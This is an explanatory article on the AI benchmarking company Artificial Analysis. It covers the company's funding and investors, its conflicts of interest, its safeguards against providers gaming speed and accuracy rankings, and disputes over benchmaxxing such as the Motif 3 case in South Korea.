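# Artificial Analysis: its funding, its independence and the disputes over its AI rankings

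## What Artificial Analysis publishes, what it sells and who has invested in it

Artificial Analysis is a San Francisco company that tests AI models, along with the cloud services and chips that run them, and publishes rankings free on its website. Micah Hill-Smith, its chief executive, and George Cameron, its chief product officer, started it as a side project in 2023 and put it online in January 2024. Its best-known product, the Intelligence Index, combines a language model's results on nine tests into a single score. The company's about page, *The benchmark of AI*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the organisations that have publicly cited it, along with the US Federal Reserve, Bloomberg and *The Economist*. The first four are labs, companies that train AI models, and the ranking includes their models. Labs also buy the firm's services, so its finances matter to anyone who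 relies on the ranking.

The founders told the company's story in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with Shawn Wang, who is also one of their investors. In 2023 Hill-Smith was building a research assistant for lawyers and needed to find the smallest model that could handle each step of the program. He found that almost nobody was measuring models independently, let alone comparing their accuracy with their speed and price. The labs' own figures were little help because each lab prompted its model differently. His example was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google tested with 32 worked examples per topic to get a higher score than OpenAI's GPT-4 on a common benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). So the founders ran every test themselves, in the same way for every model, and paid for the tests with their own money.

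The site became more useful as models multiplied. Cameron singled out the release of Mixtral 8x7B, a strong open-weights model, which anyone can download and run. Providers, the companies that sell access to models running on their own servers, could now offer the same model at different speeds and prices, and developers wanted to compare them. By August 2026, the company reported covering more than 500 models and 100 providers, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*.

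### How the Intelligence Index works

The index is a weighted average of four categories in version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October 2026. Each category counts for a quarter of the score, but the weights within a category are uneven. The table follows Artificial Analysis's published methodology for version 5.0.1, a minor revision.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
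|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for simulated business projects that run over several weeks (91 tasks) | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows across simulated business apps (657 tasks) | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions on long professional documents (100 tasks) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainer to accept the result (132 tasks) | 15% |
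| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a computer's command line (66 tasks) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research workflows on the command line (70 tasks) | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems (40 problems) | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or admit ignorance (3,000 questions) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer hard reasoning and knowledge questions (1,000 questions) | 10% |

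If a lab raised its model's score on FrontierCode 2.0 from 40% to 50% and its other scores stayed the same, the model's index score would rise by 1.5 points, because FrontierCode 2.0 has a weight of 15%. The same gain on GDP.pdf would add half a point.

Artificial Analysis converts the results of two tests before adding them to the total. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons with a method first used in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best rating when version 5 came out, at 1,812, which converts to 65.6 on a scale of 100 and adds 9.8 points to the model's total. AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of the total, with 10% for correct answers and 5% for admitting ignorance instead of guessing wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of the cases where it did not know the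 answer, so it gets about two of those five points.

A gap of a few points in the index can therefore reflect a large difference in one skill or a small one in all of them. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above its predecessor and second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A model could gain those five points by scoring five points higher on every test, or by scoring 33 points higher on FrontierCode alone.

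Besides the index, the company's site offers free access to charts of speed and price, a separate index for coding agents (programs in which a model writes and runs code by itself), and "arenas" where the public votes on images and videos. The company aims to test leading models within 24 hours of their release.

### Subscriptions and private testing

Hill-Smith told Latent Space that nobody pays to appear on the website. The money comes from large organisations that use AI and from companies that build it.

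Organisations that use AI mostly buy reports and data from Artificial Analysis. The reports include a quarterly industry review with a separate edition on China, a survey of how companies are adopting AI, and guides for executives. One guide covers whether a big company should pay a provider for each request, have someone manage a dedicated installation, or lease chips and run the model itself. In its review for the third quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions "starting from $3K per quarter" and invited readers to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises" in taking one, which implies that labs subscribe too.

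In November 2026 the company's pricing page, *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, offered a Pro plan at $417 a month per seat, with reports, data exports and access for the customer's own software. The page also lists a saving of $984 for yearly billing. It does not make clear whether the $417 already includes that saving, but it appears to, because twelve payments of $499 come to $5,988, and subtracting $984 leaves $5,004, or $417 a month. A year of Pro would then cost less than half the $12,000 price of the cheapest subscription in 2025, although the two packages may differ. Organisations with 150 or more employees negotiate an Enterprise contract, which adds workshops, strategic advice and forecasts of the market for computing power.

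Custom benchmarking is the other main product. A customer commissions tests to its own specification, and the results stay out of the public rankings. An ordinary business might use this to compare models on its own kind of work. Cameron said that the company also does it for AI companies, to help them understand what they have built. The company's services page ends with an invitation to labs that want "private benchmarking and launch support". The 2025 review described a product called AI Launch Support as providing "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation".

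Launch support is the paid service most closely tied to the rankings, because the lab that buys it is about to release a model that Artificial Analysis will score publicly. How often labs buy it is unknown. On 1 September 2026 Artificial Analysis posted that it had "supported" Anthropic with a pre-release evaluation of Claude Fable 5.1, which entered the index in first place with 66 points. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reproduced the post, which does not state whether Anthropic paid. Early access also has an innocent use, because it lets a tester have results ready on the day of release.

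By August 2026 customers could also build tests without help from the company's staff. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Optima* introduced a service that lets users create a benchmark by uploading examples of a task or describing it, and run it on the leading models. The service reports quality along with cost and time per task. One early tester wanted to know which model could do a finance agent's work at a tenth of the cost.

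### Why testing costs have risen

Hill-Smith recalled that all the testing cost a few hundred dollars at first. There were few models, and they gave short answers to lists of questions. Then labs began to release reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word, so these steps add to the bill. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a 2025 article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 running seven benchmarks on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and $109 running them on its non-reasoning GPT-4o. o1 produced eight times as many tokens but cost 25 times as much, so higher prices per token must account for a good part of the difference. The article discloses that Ng is an investor in Artificial Analysis.

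Agentic tests have raised the cost of testing again. The model works through each task over many turns, opening files and running code, and at each turn it processes the growing record of its work. GPT-6 Astra shows the effect fairly clearly, because its list price stayed at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens while the index changed. In September 2026, on version 4.1.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* put the cost at $1.67 per task and $3,013 for the whole run. By 29 September the figure was $3.26 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Four weeks later, on version 5, it was $6.24. The cost per task had almost quadrupled, most likely because the tests now require more work.

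Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in November with 65 points, cost far more, at $26.54 per task, and took an average of 44 minutes on each. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* records 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. At Anthropic's list price of $40 per million tokens, the output alone costs $11,000. The input would add about $4,500 even if every token qualified for the 98% discount on text that the provider has already processed.

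The actual cost is probably even higher. Cameron said in January 2026 that the published cost assumed each test was run once, whereas the company repeats tests until it knows a model's index score to within about one point either way, at 95% confidence. Many models also have several effort settings, which control how long they work on a problem, and the company tests each setting separately. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum effort, and its score rose from 35 to 58.

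Who pays these costs is only partly known. When Wang asked in the interview whether labs give discounts, the reply in the transcript was "there is a mix", with no figures. The conversation then turned to the special access points that labs sometimes open for testers.

### The investors

Artificial Analysis raised outside money through AI Grant, a start-up programme created by the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, as part of its fourth batch. Latent Space describes the company as one of the few in the programme to have raised a full seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares, from the two men.

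Published figures for the company's total funding differ widely. Simplify's *Artificial Analysis*, a profile on a jobs site, lists $250,000, while the recruitment service Standout lists $3.5 million. The lower figure looks like a mistake. In 2023 AI Grant offered every start-up it accepted $250,000 in exchange for a right to shares at a later funding round, and it explained that Friedman and Gross made larger investments separately, from $1 million upwards. Simplify seems to have recorded the AI Grant investment and missed the seed round. It also places the company's headquarters in Newark, Delaware, while the company itself gives San Francisco. The $3.5 million figure is therefore better, but it is still uncertain because Standout cites no source for it, and only the "we" in its profile suggests that the text came from the company. Neither site lists a later round, although Simplify's entry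 includes news from November 2026.

AI Grant's terms in 2023 also included $350,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud and $50,000 in credits from OpenAI. If the fourth batch received a similar package, Artificial Analysis had some of its early computing paid for by companies whose products it measures.

Besides Friedman and Gross, the about page names six backers: Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo, Clem Delangue, Guillermo Rauch, Shawn Wang and Charlie Songhurst. Several have ties to companies in the rankings. D'Angelo, of the question-and-answer site Quora and its chatbot service Poe, joined OpenAI's board in 2018. Ng joined Amazon's board in 2024, and Songhurst joined Meta's in January 2025. Delangue is a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weights models. Rauch was chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel when AI Grant listed him in 2023, and Wang hosts Latent Space.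 Standout links Friedman to Meta and Gross to the AI lab Safe Superintelligence, but its list is undated and mixes past and present jobs. Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in mid-2025. The about page does not give the size of anyone's stake or describe any role the backers have in running the company.

The company publishes even less about its income. Hill-Smith said that the business was "working out pretty sustainably" but gave no figure, and the pricing, services and about pages don't state revenue. The company had just over 20 employees in January 2026, and Standout's undated profile lists more than 30. A seed round of $3.5 million would not cover that many San Francisco salaries and the testing for long, so customers are presumably paying for most of these costs. It is harder to tell who those customers are, because the logos on the company's pages appear under headings such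 as "Publicly referenced by", and an organisation can cite a ranking without buying anything. The pages also don't break income down between businesses that use AI and the labs and providers whose products the company ranks.

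## Whether a company paid by AI firms can rank them fairly

Artificial Analysis sells services to some of the companies it ranks. This is a conflict of interest because it gives the company a reason to favour its customers, whether or not it does. The rankings would be biased if a payment changed a score or the choice of tests. No documented case shows a payment changing an Artificial Analysis ranking. There is still dispute over how the rankings could be influenced without anyone noticing, and how much of that influence the company's safeguards would catch.

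### The company's defence

The founders defended the company's independence in the January 2026 interview with Latent Space. The setting was friendly, since the interviewer, Wang, is also an investor in the company. When Wang called Artificial Analysis the new Gartner, referring to the research firm that advises large companies on technology, Cameron answered, "you can't pay us for better results".

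Hill-Smith's argument was commercial. Nobody pays to be on the website, he said, because there is "no use doing what we do unless it's independent". Labs want to cite the rankings because the public trusts them. If one lab could buy a few points, those points would soon be worth little, even to that lab. Cameron added that private testing is "very different" from the public benchmarks, which have no commercial model behind them. On its pricing page, the company goes a little further, promising that providers cannot pay for results, a listing or changes to the methodology. The promise about methodology matters most, because a customer could gain more from a choice of tests that favors its models than from an altered score.

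This is a good argument against selling scores outright but a weaker one against small favours, because a reputation suffers only when somebody finds out. Cameron said in the interview that staff choose by hand which models the site's charts highlight by default (14 at the time). Nobody has shown that a customer influenced that list, but an outsider couldn't tell if one had.

### Customers, free access and investors

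Without a public list of customers, outsiders cannot measure the size of the conflict of interest. A lab that buys one subscription has little influence over the company, but one that also buys private tests and launch support might have more.

*Reddit User Accuses Artificial Analysis of Manipulating LLM Index Weights*, a news summary, reports that a Reddit user accused the company of setting the index's weights in version 4.1.1 to keep Anthropic's Claude above open-weights rivals. The summary mentions no payment. The lack of a proven case of favouritism is only mildly reassuring because the contracts are private. But some of the index's tests are public, so a rival lab could rerun them for a few thousand dollars and expose a badly wrong score.

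Labs and providers also help with the cost of testing. A second transcript of the Latent Space episode, which separates the speakers, attributes the vague answer about discounts to Hill-Smith. The company's written policy for its speed tests is more specific. *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* lists three kinds of access, which are anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and keys that providers supply for benchmarking. The amounts are not public. Free access is common in product reviewing and saves money that the company would otherwise have to earn, perhaps from the same labs, but a lab that provides it can also withdraw it.

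Several investors hold or have held posts at ranked companies, including board seats at OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. Wang joined Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, in 2025. The investors would lose money if Artificial Analysis were caught favouring anyone, because its business depends on its reputation. But they may have much more at stake in the ranked companies. Artificial Analysis has not published any rule about what its backers may see or discuss before results come out.

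### Early access and private endpoints

Labs often let Artificial Analysis test a model before its release. Google did so with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis had a result ready for the launch that put the model three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race*. The lab decides who gets this access. Artificial Analysis aims to publish within 24 hours of a release, so it would not want to lose that access, even if the lab pays it nothing.

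Labs usually give a tester early access by opening a private access point, called an endpoint. Hill-Smith acknowledged that the model behind it may differ from the one the public later gets.

The company had run into this problem in September 2024. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, released an open-weights model, Reflection 70B, and described it as the best in the world. Artificial Analysis downloaded the model and found that on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, it scored no better than Meta's older Llama 3 70B. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave the company access to a private version, which did much better, though not as well as he had claimed. Artificial Analysis published that result but warned that it could not verify what it had tested. It also asked why the public version differed from the private one, as VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection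 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) recounts.

Some users suspected that the private version was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI ran it, denied this. About a month later he published the model's weights and training data, along with a report in which he attributed some of the high scores to a bug in his testing code. After he corrected the bug, the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, while its MMLU score rose slightly, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024). Doubts remained, partly because a month was long enough to train a new model that matched his account.

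Artificial Analysis handled the Reflection 70B case well. Anyone could download the model, so the company could compare the public version with the private one straight away. But most leading models, such as Gemini and Claude, are closed, so it can't make that comparison until the lab puts them on sale.

### The mystery shopper policy

After that point the company can check the lab's word by posing as an ordinary customer. Staff register an account under an address outside the company's domain, so the lab or provider cannot link it to Artificial Analysis. They repeat the intelligence and speed tests through that account and compare the results with those from the declared one. If identical requests produce materially different results, the company investigates. Its written terms for providers allow it to withhold the figures, publish those from the ordinary account instead, remove the provider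 from the rankings or publicly disclose what happened.

Hill-Smith said that the company tells labs about the policy and that none has objected, because each wants to believe that its competitors can't manipulate the results. This is plausible, but it is the founder's own account, and a lab can want its rivals policed while hoping to escape notice itself. Rivalry also protects only against favours to one competitor, since no large lab would have a reason to complain about a scoring method that favoured all the large labs over smaller ones.

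The check has technical limits too. The index has a margin of error of about one point, so two scores for the same model could differ by about 1.4 points by chance, and a swap that raised a lab's score by less than that might go unnoticed in the total. Repeating the whole index is also expensive, and Hill-Smith gave no schedule for it.

A lab or provider might also recognise the test itself. Several benchmarks are public, so software could search incoming requests for their questions, whichever account sent them. Artificial Analysis forbids providers to identify its traffic by "payloads, or traffic patterns", which suggests that using a false name is not enough to hide it. The prompts for its speed tests come from a large and varied set, so they are harder to spot.

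*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether a service is running an altered model. The tester collects many answers from the service and many from a trusted copy of the model, then calculates whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. The test can reveal an altered model even when its average score looks normal, but it requires a trusted copy, which only the lab has if the model is closed.

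### How providers could game their rankings

Providers have more ways to cheat than labs do, because they compete on speed and price as well as accuracy. A provider normally processes requests from many customers in one batch. If it put Artificial Analysis's requests in a smaller batch, or sent them to reserved chips, it would look faster than it is for other customers. It could also round a model's numbers to save memory, which is called quantization, and serve the result under the full version's name. Artificial Analysis's terms forbid providers to do any of this selectively, and the company checks every endpoint through independent accounts.

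Those accounts don't help when every customer gets the same inferior service. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-120b at 11 providers, running a set of problems from a US mathematics competition 32 times at each. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, by the developer Simon Willison (2025), lists the median scores. Six providers reached 93.3%, while Amazon got 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80%. CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, got 36.7%.

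A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure's low score came from a bug in which outdated software ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort instead of high. Microsoft fixed it, and by 20 August Azure had reached 93.3%, while Amazon's score had slipped to 80%. The comparison with other providers exposed Azure's fault. Testing through a disguised account would not have caught it, because ordinary customers were getting the same weakened model.

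The episode is also modest evidence of independence. Artificial Analysis published poor scores for Microsoft and Amazon, even though both companies cite its rankings. Andrew Ng, an investor in Artificial Analysis, was also on Amazon's board at the time.

A year later, Artificial Analysis turned this kind of comparison into a regular ranking, the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which it announced on 4 August with three open-weights models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company runs the official version of each model on its own servers and tests it on three things: using software tools, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. It then gives each provider the same tests and expresses the provider's scores as percentages of those from the company's own copy. On gpt-oss-120b, some providers scored 22% on the tool test, while the company's copy scored 37%. That is 59% of the company's result,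 so a provider that matched the company's copy on the other two tests would score about 86% overall.

The new index addresses a weakness in the speed rankings, where a provider could rank higher by serving a worse model faster. It cannot cover closed models because Artificial Analysis has no copies of them to run.

### Tests built by companies with an interest

These checks don't show whether the choice of tests is fair. Testing through a disguised account can reveal that a company has swapped in a different model, but the questions are the same as those used with the declared account, so any bias towards one kind of model would affect both results equally. Companies with products to sell have created a growing share of the questions.

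| Test | Builder | What the builder sells | Where the test counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | The coding agent Devin | Intelligence Index, 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Zapier | Software that automates office workflows | Intelligence Index, 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Surge AI | Human-made data for training and testing models | Intelligence Index, 5% |
| CWE-Bench-AA | Collinear AI | Tools for testing and improving models | Cyber Index |
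| DeepsecBench-AA | Vercel | Web hosting and tools for building AI applications | Cyber Index |

The first three make up a quarter of the Intelligence Index. If all three favoured a model by ten points, its total would rise by 2.5 points, enough to change the order of two close competitors.

The Cyber Index measures how well models find and repair security flaws in software. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched it on 25 September with an alliance of four companies. Collinear AI and Vercel each contributed a test, and researchers at Berkeley supplied the third. IBM and NVIDIA advised on scope and method. Both release their own models, and NVIDIA also sells the chips on which many labs train and run theirs. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, is also an investor in Artificial Analysis.

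A company that helps build a test can have an interest in the results without meaning to slant them. Cognition would naturally choose coding tasks like the ones its customers bring, and those may suit the models that work best in its own product. Surge AI sells data to labs, so a lab that buys from it may have trained on material resembling the test. Zapier benefits if businesses come to see automated workflows as a job for AI. There is no evidence that any of these interests has changed a score.

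Using such tests has practical advantages. Zapier knows more about office workflows than most academics do, and a realistic benchmark takes expert labour that Artificial Analysis would otherwise have to pay for. Artificial Analysis also runs the tests itself and can change the scoring. Under the AutomationBench rules in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks something it should have left alone, and a program checks the outcome, which leaves little room for favouritism in the marking. However, the tasks are private, which makes it harder for labs to prepare but also stops outsiders from judging whether the selection is fair. Because Zapier built the benchmark, it is better placed than any outsider to know what is in it.

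Hill-Smith told Wang that partnerships with companies required some care over independence, but that he was comfortable with them "with the right disclosure". Artificial Analysis has worked on a legal benchmark with Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms; its *AI Model Evaluations* describes the benchmark as a collaboration. In November 2026 it helped to launch a test from Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models it ranks. Neither test counts towards the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis names the companies that build the tests, which is useful, but readers would also need to know whether those companies are its customers.

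Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose labs are themselves ranked, also judge the entries in AA-Briefcase, the business-project test that carries 15% of the index. A model might give higher scores to answers written in its own style, so Artificial Analysis divides the judging among the three labs' models. This reduces the advantage to any one of the three, but does less for labs such as Meta or DeepSeek, which have no model on the panel. The company told Latent Space that it had found no such bias when Gemini 3 Pro judged an earlier test.

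### How Arena and Epoch AI handle the same problem

Other evaluators take money from labs too. Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks chatbots by asking people which of two anonymous answers is better. It also sells evaluation services to AI companies. *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, from the investor research site Sacra, counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside about 400 models in the public ranking.

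The best-known criticism of Arena concerns those private tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT, found that Arena let some large companies test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The Decoder reported that Meta tested at least 27 versions between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, while Google tested ten and Amazon seven. Meta later acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for the ranking. Cohere trains models that compete with those of all three companies, so its researchers had an interest in the study's findings.

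Picking the best of many results raises a score even if the versions are equally good. If 27 versions differed only by chance, the top score would be about two standard deviations above the average. Labs can also buy private tests from Artificial Analysis and could use them to choose between candidates. Luck would help them less in those tests, since a margin of error of one point either way implies a standard deviation of about half a point. The luckiest of 27 would gain roughly one point and would probably lose it when the company tested the released model again. The study therefore shows how private testing can distort a ranking even when nobody pays for a better score, but its findings don't apply directly to Artificial Analysis.

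Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, depends mainly on donations and publishes the larger ones. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. It also names the companies Epoch has worked with, including Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's role is the most sensitive because it was Epoch's partner in developing FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch uses FrontierMath to compare OpenAI's models with their rivals. In 2026 they also worked together on an audit of the benchmark's data.

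Epoch is a non-profit but still has conflicts of interest, and it invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks. Its disclosures omit its fees for work with companies and may also leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. But a reader who doubts a FrontierMath score can look up whether the lab behind the model has worked with Epoch, and on what. Artificial Analysis publishes no such list for the labs and providers it ranks.

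## Whether high scores show ability or preparation for the tests

An honest tester can still publish misleading scores if labs have prepared their models for its tests. Critics often say this has happened with the Intelligence Index, but they tend to treat three complaints with different causes as one.

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Contamination may be accidental, because labs train on web text, where people post and discuss test questions.

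Benchmaxxing means tuning a model to score well on known benchmarks without an equal gain in general ability. A lab can do this without seeing the questions. If a benchmark asks models to handle requests from bank customers, for example, the lab can write thousands of similar requests and train the model on them.

Saturation, which involves no misconduct, occurs when the best models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them, much as an easy exam doesn't show which student in a class is best.

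Test makers can address contamination by writing new questions and saturation by writing harder ones. Benchmaxxing is more difficult to prevent, because a lab can prepare for any kind of task it expects. It is also difficult to prove, because a lab that trains its model on office work might want a better score or a model that is better at office work, and the training data could look the same either way.

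When Wang asked him on Latent Space about ways to manipulate benchmarks, Hill-Smith conceded that the biggest problem was that labs aim at whatever people measure. He was not accusing them of training on the test questions. His example was competition mathematics, at which models had become exceptional. He said that skill has some relevance to coding, but "it's clearly not one for one". Scores on a widely watched test can rise without an equal rise in general ability, and he saw "no silver bullet" except building new tests.

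### Motif 3 and the South Korean contest

The problem became a public dispute in South Korea in August 2026. The science ministry was running a contest to develop a national AI model and used the Intelligence Index to help score the second round. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert assessments for 35 and user trials for 25, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The index supplied 25 of the benchmark points, and a government agency's test of Korean and safety supplied the other 15.

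Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined the contest late, scored highest on the index with its model Motif 3 but finished last overall. The other three entrants went through. The table's last column shows what the totals would have been under a different way of converting index scores into points.

| Entrant | Intelligence Index | Official total | Total if the index leader had received all 25 points |
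|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 | about 80 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 | about 80 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 | about 78 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 65.8 | about 79 |

Jeong (2026), in *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락*, reported that the vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, acknowledged Motif 3's benchmark result at a briefing on 18 August but said the model had rated lower than its rivals on usability. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores, but said it did not want to rejoin the contest. The ministry published the scores on 27 August. Motif had come first on the index and last on everything else, according to Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수*.

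Motif also complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four. The ministry had in effect divided each index score by four, so Motif's 47.4 became 11.9 points out of 25. No model comes close to 100 on the index, so about a third of those 25 points were unattainable. Claude Fable 5.1, which led the index two weeks later with 66, would have earned 16.5. If the ministry had given the leader all 25 points and scaled the other scores in proportion, Motif would have advanced and LG would have been eliminated.

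The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the entrants and announced them publicly. Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, also defended the conversion in the newspaper column *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026). He argued that nobody knows exactly what a gap of 16 index points means in practice, so it was right not to let such a gap decide the contest. He also warned that if the index alone chose the winner, every team would train for it, and public money would go into raising scores on a private company's leaderboard. This is a good reason to limit the weight of the index, but a poor one for a conversion that made its real weight smaller than the announced 25 points.

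The benchmaxxing accusation arose from Motif's work with AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas and sells data to improve them. AfterQuery announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3 and listed four benchmarks on which the model had done well. Seo (2026) pointed out in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변* that two of them, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, were in the index at the time, and another had been in an earlier version. Rival companies said a lab could easily raise its score by targeting particular tests, and they called on Motif to publish its results from before and after the partnership.

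Rivals called Motif's purchase of data from AfterQuery benchmaxxing. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, denied that the aim was a better score and gave a plausible explanation for the purchase. He said that AfterQuery sells data on many kinds of agentic tasks, that a model needs such data to be generally useful, and that its score then rises because it has become better at those tasks.

The ministry said that Artificial Analysis had investigated and found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, which is learning a test's peculiarities instead of the underlying skill. Seo's *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토* (2026) reports that critics answered that the company sees only a model's output, not how the lab trained it. This objection has some force because training on thousands of similar tasks might leave no traces in the output, although memorised answers can.

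Motif's low marks elsewhere are also inconclusive. A model built for the index would be likely to get them, but the index tests models only in English, so Motif 3 may just have been weaker in Korean. Users may also have preferred better-known brands, and Motif asked whether they knew whose model they were trying. The before-and-after scores that its rivals wanted would be better evidence, especially if they covered tests that AfterQuery had not advertised.

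The agency handling the objection dismissed it on 10 September, reportedly without giving specific reasons, but the ministry promised to explain the decision to Motif separately (Kim, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각*). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had already said that the evaluation system needed a fundamental rethink because AI was changing every three to six months. Companies in the next round asked for benchmarks to count for less.

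### A small model with a large score

A similar argument began that August over Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and can run on a good laptop. It scored 52 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. Willison (2026) called Qwen 3.8 27B "a truly astonishing model" in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

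In *Now we have independent numbers*, a discussion on Qwen 3.8 27B's Hugging Face page, one user refused to believe that the model's score was legitimate. The user predicted that it would rank far below the larger models on Arena, where people vote on answers, and probably below its predecessor, Qwen 3.5 27B. In erdaltoprak's *Qwen 3.8 27B*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, a user called CMay reported that the model had solved a private test problem that only one other model small enough to run at home had solved. One problem is weak evidence, but the lab could hardly have prepared for it because it was private.

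CMay added that the model took 12 and a half minutes and used five times as many tokens as the other one. This suggests that it could have scored well without cheating, by working longer. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* records 160 million output tokens for the whole index, against a median of 43 million for comparable models. Willison (2026) ran the model on his own machines and also found it excellent but prone to "wildly overthinking things". The index gives no extra credit for short answers, so a small model can make up for its size with longer ones. A score earned this way shows real ability, but that ability is less useful to someone waiting for the answer.

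Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain all of Qwen3.8 27B's improvement. The preceding model, Qwen 3.6 27B, scored 38, according to a commenter on anana_'s *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*. Better training, more preparation for the tests, or both could also have contributed to the 14-point rise.

### Replacing saturated tests

Artificial Analysis deals with saturation by retiring tests. Version 4.0 of the index, released in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge; AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems; and LiveCodeBench, which tests programming. On AIME, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 96.9% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 96.7%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from Ng's DeepLearning.AI. That difference is too small to help anyone choose between them. The article suggested that contamination and tuning might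 have contributed to such high scores, so saturation can overlap with both problems.

The new tests included office work, factual questions with a penalty for guessing, and CritPt, a set of unpublished physics problems. VentureBeat reported that top scores fell from 73 to about 50. The drop came from the change in tests, not from worse models, and it left room for scores to rise.

The room for higher scores soon began to shrink. GPT-5.2 had the best score on CritPt in January, at 11.5%. By October, seven leading models could solve 30 of the 70 problems in a revised version on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis removed those problems, and GPT-6 Astra still scored 72% on the remaining 40. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because models could now run code, but they show how quickly a hard test can become easy. In October, Artificial Analysis also removed GDPval-AA, the office-work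 test added in January, from the index.

Replacing tests also reduces the value of benchmaxxing, because a lab's preparation for an old test may not help with its successor. Version 4.3 replaced the two tests then in the index that AfterQuery had advertised in connection with Motif 3. τ³-Banking was replaced with a broader test of office workflows, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a harder edition. But frequent changes make scores harder to compare over time, and the company admitted when it announced version 4.2 that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. With version 5 it introduced a separate Progress Index to track models on one continuous scale.

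### Hiding the questions

The company also guards against preparation by withholding part of the tests from publication. Private or held-out material made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on 4 September, while the Korean dispute was still open.

These percentages count both tests that hide their questions and tests that hide only their answers. In version 4.2, the company listed AA-Briefcase as having a private test set, but only the "solutions" of CritPt as held out. Hiding only the answers gives less protection, because a lab that can read the questions can pay experts or use a strong model to answer them, then train on the results. If the questions are hidden too, the lab can only guess what the test contains.

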